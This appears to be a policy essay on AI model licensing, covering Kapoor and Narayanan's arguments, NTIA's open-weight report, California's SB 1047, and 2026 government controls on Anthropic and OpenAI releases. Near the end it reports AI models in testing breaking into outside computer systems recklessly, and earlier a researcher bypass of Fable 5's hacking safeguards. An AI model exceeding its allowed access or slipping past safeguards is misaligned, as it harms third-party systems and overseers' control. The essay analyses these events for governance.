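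Howard also argued that training a model cannot itself be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But he warned of thieves and ambitious insiders, and a development license is meant to guard against both. Howard's essay compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can misuse, eight months before Kapoor and Narayanan published the same comparison. Howard had been talking with them, so it is hard to know whose idea it was.

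The paper on open models has the best-documented influence on government. President Biden ordered a report on open-weight models in October 2023, and NTIA released it the following July. The report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), cites Kapoor and colleagues repeatedly and assesses open models by their marginal risk. NTIA received 332 comments, and Microsoft, Meta and several civil-society groups were among the others who asked it to focus on marginal risk. The citations are evidence that the 2024 paper influenced NTIA, but not that the licensing post did.

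NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and be ready to restrict access. In a hypothetical example in the appendix, someone with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that specialty suppliers sell without legal restrictions. NTIA says the government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials, and Kapoor and Narayanan would start with the materials.

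NTIA also noticed a weakness in the approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous may come after its release, when nobody can take it back. The agency suggested watching the best closed models for early signs of danger, because open models tend to match them within months or years. Commenters' estimates of the lag ranged from about six months to a year and a half. That lag is much shorter than the delay for a group with a small, fixed budget, because the developers of open models include companies as rich as Meta.

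The main legislative fight of 2024 was over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would not have required a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the bill covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued them if they failed to do so. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

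Critics most often complained that the threshold would cover more and more models as computing became cheaper, and legislators responded by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train. The complaint resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's point about falling costs, but anyone familiar with computer prices could have made it, so the resemblance is not evidence that their post shaped the debate. Cheaper hardware also brings ordinary models above a fixed compute threshold, while better algorithms let powerful models stay below it. About two weeks before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

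Ball wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. They share Kapoor and Narayanan's distrust of compute thresholds, but they would regulate the largest AI developers as companies, perhaps those that spend more than a certain amount on research each year. They also warn that rules on how AI is used, which Kapoor and Narayanan generally prefer, can be more burdensome than rules on models.

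### Nonproliferation and resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to licensing in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. Their case against nonproliferation repeats nearly every point of the 2023 argument and includes a historical example of the risk of monoculture, the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They still do not consider what a society might gain from a few years' delay.

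One new objection is that nonproliferation is brittle. If a country relies on keeping powerful models scarce, it is badly exposed when someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary trains an equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the policy draws attention away from defenses that would work in either case. The objection is a good reason not to rely on licenses alone, but a government can license models and improve its defenses at the same time, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend. The essay offers no evidence that licensing displaces work on defenses.

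Another addition is that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that much safety research needs. A license could require companies to admit outside researchers, but those researchers would then depend on the goodwill of the firms they were examining.

In place of nonproliferation, the essay recommends resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan group the possible measures under four headings:

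- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets;
- building the knowledge and expertise that good policy needs, for instance through research funding and transparency rules for developers;
- preparing defenses that help whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

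They think nobody should regret adopting the first three groups of policies. Many supporters of licensing would agree, and California's bill overlapped with these policies in calling for safety plans from developers.

The essay also makes a moral argument that the 2023 post lacked, which is that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Kapoor and Narayanan count the belief that AI may cause a catastrophe among these, since experts' estimates of the probability differ enormously and rest on personal judgment. Requiring a license restricts freedom in a way that spending money on defenses does not. They believe that many of the scholars who opposed the California bill did so because they thought the government was exceeding its authority.

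This principle is hard to apply, because someone has to decide which beliefs reasonable people can reject, and people who think a model may kill them have not consented to its release. The objection would also weaken as evidence accumulated. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call biological weapons a real danger, so if tests showed that a model gave amateurs substantial help in making them, a rule against publishing the model would no longer rest on a contested belief.

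Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their own approach could go badly wrong. Promoting open models makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They want policymakers to prefer measures that do no harm if their assumptions are mistaken, and promoting open models does not meet that standard. They advise promoting open models cautiously for now and being ready to change course, though a government could do so only for future releases because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

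## What de facto licensing in 2026 shows

In 2026 the US government began deciding when companies could release some of their frontier models, although Congress had passed no law requiring a license. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from opposite sides of American politics, both call this de facto licensing.

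### From a request to an order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. It gave Mythos only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, a program for defending software. The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials worried that Mythos would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. No law gave the White House the power to require this. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating large AI developers as companies and later advised the administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

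On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers who joined would let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them, and would choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. A threshold based on capabilities, which Altman preferred in 2023, avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but outsiders cannot check a classified one.

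Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the same part nonetheless sets up a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders, and Fable 5, with safeguards that block most requests related to hacking, went to the general public. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

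Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose "a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

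On June 26, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get its new models at first. OpenAI agreed to this without waiting for an order. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) explained in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and that three bills to regulate frontier AI were before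 Congress.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan said in May

Kapoor and Narayanan had returned to the subject in May, when the executive order was still a rumor. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. They proposed three features that mark an intervention as extraordinary, and thought a policy with more of them should have a stronger justification.

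Under Kapoor and Narayanan's test, three features make an intervention more extraordinary. The first is that it restricts people because of a harm that has not yet happened, especially when less restrictive alternatives exist. The second is that the burden falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals might misuse. The third is that the government bypasses its normal procedures and relies on emergency declarations or executive orders. The June 12 directive had all three. Anthropic knew of no harm that had resulted from a bypass, the burden fell on the company and its customers, and the government acted without a public process. A licensing law would usually have only the first two features, so it would be less extraordinary than the directive.

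Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical claim is that nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only "a few months". Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and other countries can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models, then on public access to closed ones, and perhaps also on what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

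The government did expand its control quickly. It issued the order against Anthropic ten days after the voluntary framework, and OpenAI's limited launch followed two weeks later. But a report about a closed model's safeguards prompted the June order, not the spread of open models, which was the reason Kapoor and Narayanan gave for escalation. The government withdrew the order after 18 days.

Their historical examples are also mixed. They recall that the government tried to restrict encryption software, but courts and later officials undid most of the restrictions. A 1995 bill would originally have made it a crime to post bomb-making information on the internet, but Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. These cases are evidence that governments overreach but can be made to retreat. FBI surveillance, which grew after terrorists began using dynamite, is a better example of a power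 that lasted.

In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that voluntary testing before release, which they consider a fairly mild intervention, could give defenders more time to prepare if done well. They add that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. This is close to the case for delay that Anderljung and colleagues made in 2023, which Kapoor and Narayanan had not addressed before. The remaining disagreement is about compulsion. Voluntary testing gives defenders no extra time if a developer refuses to take part or releases the model despite a bad result.

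A few months can be valuable in cybersecurity. Project Glasswing's partners had about two months with Mythos before Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, and a large software company can find and fix many flaws in that time. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider poorly defended, will probably take longer to install the fixes.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into helping such organizations, and blame the government's failure to do so on slow, obstructed policymaking. Issuing an executive order against one company is easier than coordinating many agencies and persuading Congress to pay. Yet the June 2 order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The government pursued both resilience and control over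 releases in the same order, which is some evidence against the worry that one crowds out the other. But the order provided no new money, and only asked officials to look for existing grants that might be suitable.

### What the government could enforce

The June directive was very easy to enforce because Anthropic is a well-known American company that could switch its models off, and it obeyed within hours. This confirms that a government can enforce a deployment license against a domestic company with a closed model, which Kapoor and Narayanan hardly disputed in 2023. Their argument was about people who train models in secret and the falling cost of doing so. Enforcing the June directive did not require officials to find a hidden training run or persuade a foreign government to cooperate.

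The order was also crude, since a rule against foreign users cut off Americans as well. Its legal basis was doubtful, and an essay for the Harvard Law Review calls export rules "a strained fit" for the directive. One alternative was to classify the models themselves as controlled goods, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had already criticized the June 2 executive order for relying on broad discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Anthropic obeyed the June 12 directive at once, so the directive took effect before any court could consider it.

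Open-weight models would be much harder to control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain. The courts may be another obstacle. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate such models. When the government lifted the controls on Anthropic, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how officials would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

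The directive probably didn't make anyone safer. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could write code to exploit one of those flaws. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in this result, although it reports that government researchers who tested its safeguards also considered them extremely strong. Officials may have feared that a small bypass would lead to a bigger one. That fear would have had some basis, because Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find a way around all the safeguards at once.

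### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer lag for hacking ability, the capability that worried the government. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months" is accurate for AI in general but somewhat too short for cybersecurity. In 2023, they thought a compute threshold might gain a few years, which is much longer than either lag.

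However, the lag does not measure how much time a license would add. Suppose an American company releases a closed model in January, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable open model in April, a lag of three months. Now suppose a license keeps the closed model from the public until March, while selected defenders use it. If the open model still arrives in April, the defenders gain two months in which criminals have neither model, yet the measured lag falls to one month. If the Chinese developer trains its model on the closed model's public answers, the open model might arrive later than April, and the defenders would gain more.

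The lag does indicate how long control over closed models keeps a capability from people who can run open ones. On this point the figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models. A US law against publishing weights would have blocked Ergo's release but not Kimi's, so the overall lag would still have been three months. To lengthen it, the United States would need China's cooperation or a way to slow Chinese developers, such as restricting their chip supply.

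### Who gained and who lost

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan expected licensing to protect the leading companies. The June directive instead hurt one of them, Anthropic, whose customers had to use other products for more than two weeks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the competitive gap as widening by the day. OpenAI then had to delay its launch, and complained that the process kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

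Critics worried more about the president's power than about protection for incumbents. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could secretly delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor that the president's family had invested in. Officials could also give one political party early access before an election, or demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. These abuses are hypothetical, but when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported, and that standard is vague enough to cover almost any demand.

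Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 post does not discuss the possibility that a government might control chatbots' answers in this way, so on this point the events of 2026 make a stronger case against discretionary licensing than the post does.

Early access benefited large companies, though more as users of AI than as developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were partners in Project Glasswing, so they could use Mythos to find software flaws before the public had anything comparable. They were also working with Anthropic on an industry standard for judging how serious a bypass is. A startup outside the group had neither advantage. There are good reasons to start with companies whose software millions of people use, but officials help choose the partners under the June 2 order, and being chosen is valuable.

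The resources needed for approval could also keep smaller developers out. Anthropic promised the government significant computing power, dedicated research teams, and staff to work alongside government testers. If officials came to expect this from every developer, it would be the kind of barrier Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. There is still little evidence of such a barrier, since only the richest companies were building models that drew the government's attention.

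### The case for a statute

Supporters of regulation draw the opposite lesson from these events, arguing that the government improvised because Congress had not given it a proper procedure. Transformer argues that researchers had warned for years that AI would affect national security, but legislators acted too slowly. The Foundation for American Innovation published a complaint that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Anthropic objected to the June directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

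This reading is persuasive about procedure, because a law could provide the clear standards, prompt decisions and right to go to court that the First Amendment may require anyway. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building in protections for free speech even though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. The events also suggest that without a licensing statute, the government may still license models informally, since a president who believes a model is dangerous will probably find some way to stop it.

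But a licensing law would not help with open models from abroad. It also would not automatically prevent a president from using export controls in addition to licensing, so the Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and a possible congressional veto to apply no matter which legal authority the president uses. Kapoor and Narayanan could add that a Congress able to pass a good licensing law could also pay for better defenses.

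The three bills before Congress in December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
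| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, with tests before a company uses them internally or releases them |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would create a deployment license, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as effectively formalizing the administration's current approach. The FRONTIER Act is the furthest from licensing. Its July version would have licensed the organizations that inspect developers and required transparency reports from every frontier developer, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The stricter duties depended partly on how much a developer spent on AI, and supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte said this would spare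 smaller firms. That would reduce the danger of concentration, at least until a small firm grew large enough to compete with the leaders.

### Accidents during testing

Several AI models broke into outside computer systems in 2026 while their developers were testing them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases involving Claude models. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. OpenAI, Meta and Google also acknowledged that their models had entered other organizations' systems.

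Checking customers' identities or reviewing their accounts would not have prevented these break-ins, because no malicious user was involved. Better security in the outside systems might have, so resilience still has a role. But Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing mostly concerns criminals who ignore the law, and these were accidents at companies that the government can easily find. The blogger who replied to them in 2023 complained that they overlooked accidents at careful, law-abiding companies. The 2026 break-ins were accidents of this kind, though far less serious than the catastrophe the blogger had in mind.

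They also reveal a gap in deployment licenses, since a model can do damage during testing. A development license could require companies to isolate their tests from the internet and keep the register of incidents that Anderljung and colleagues proposed. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can verify. But ordinary safety rules, backed by fines or lawsuits, could impose the same duties without requiring permission to train a model, and a licensed company can still configure a test wrongly.

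Congress has begun to consider both approaches. After the first OpenAI case (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), two representatives introduced a bill on the most powerful AI systems. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow these systems down or shut them off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would go further. It would require testing before companies use models internally, make developers liable for unintended actions that harm outsiders, and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, more than twice the time between the White House's first request about Mythos and the bills of December.
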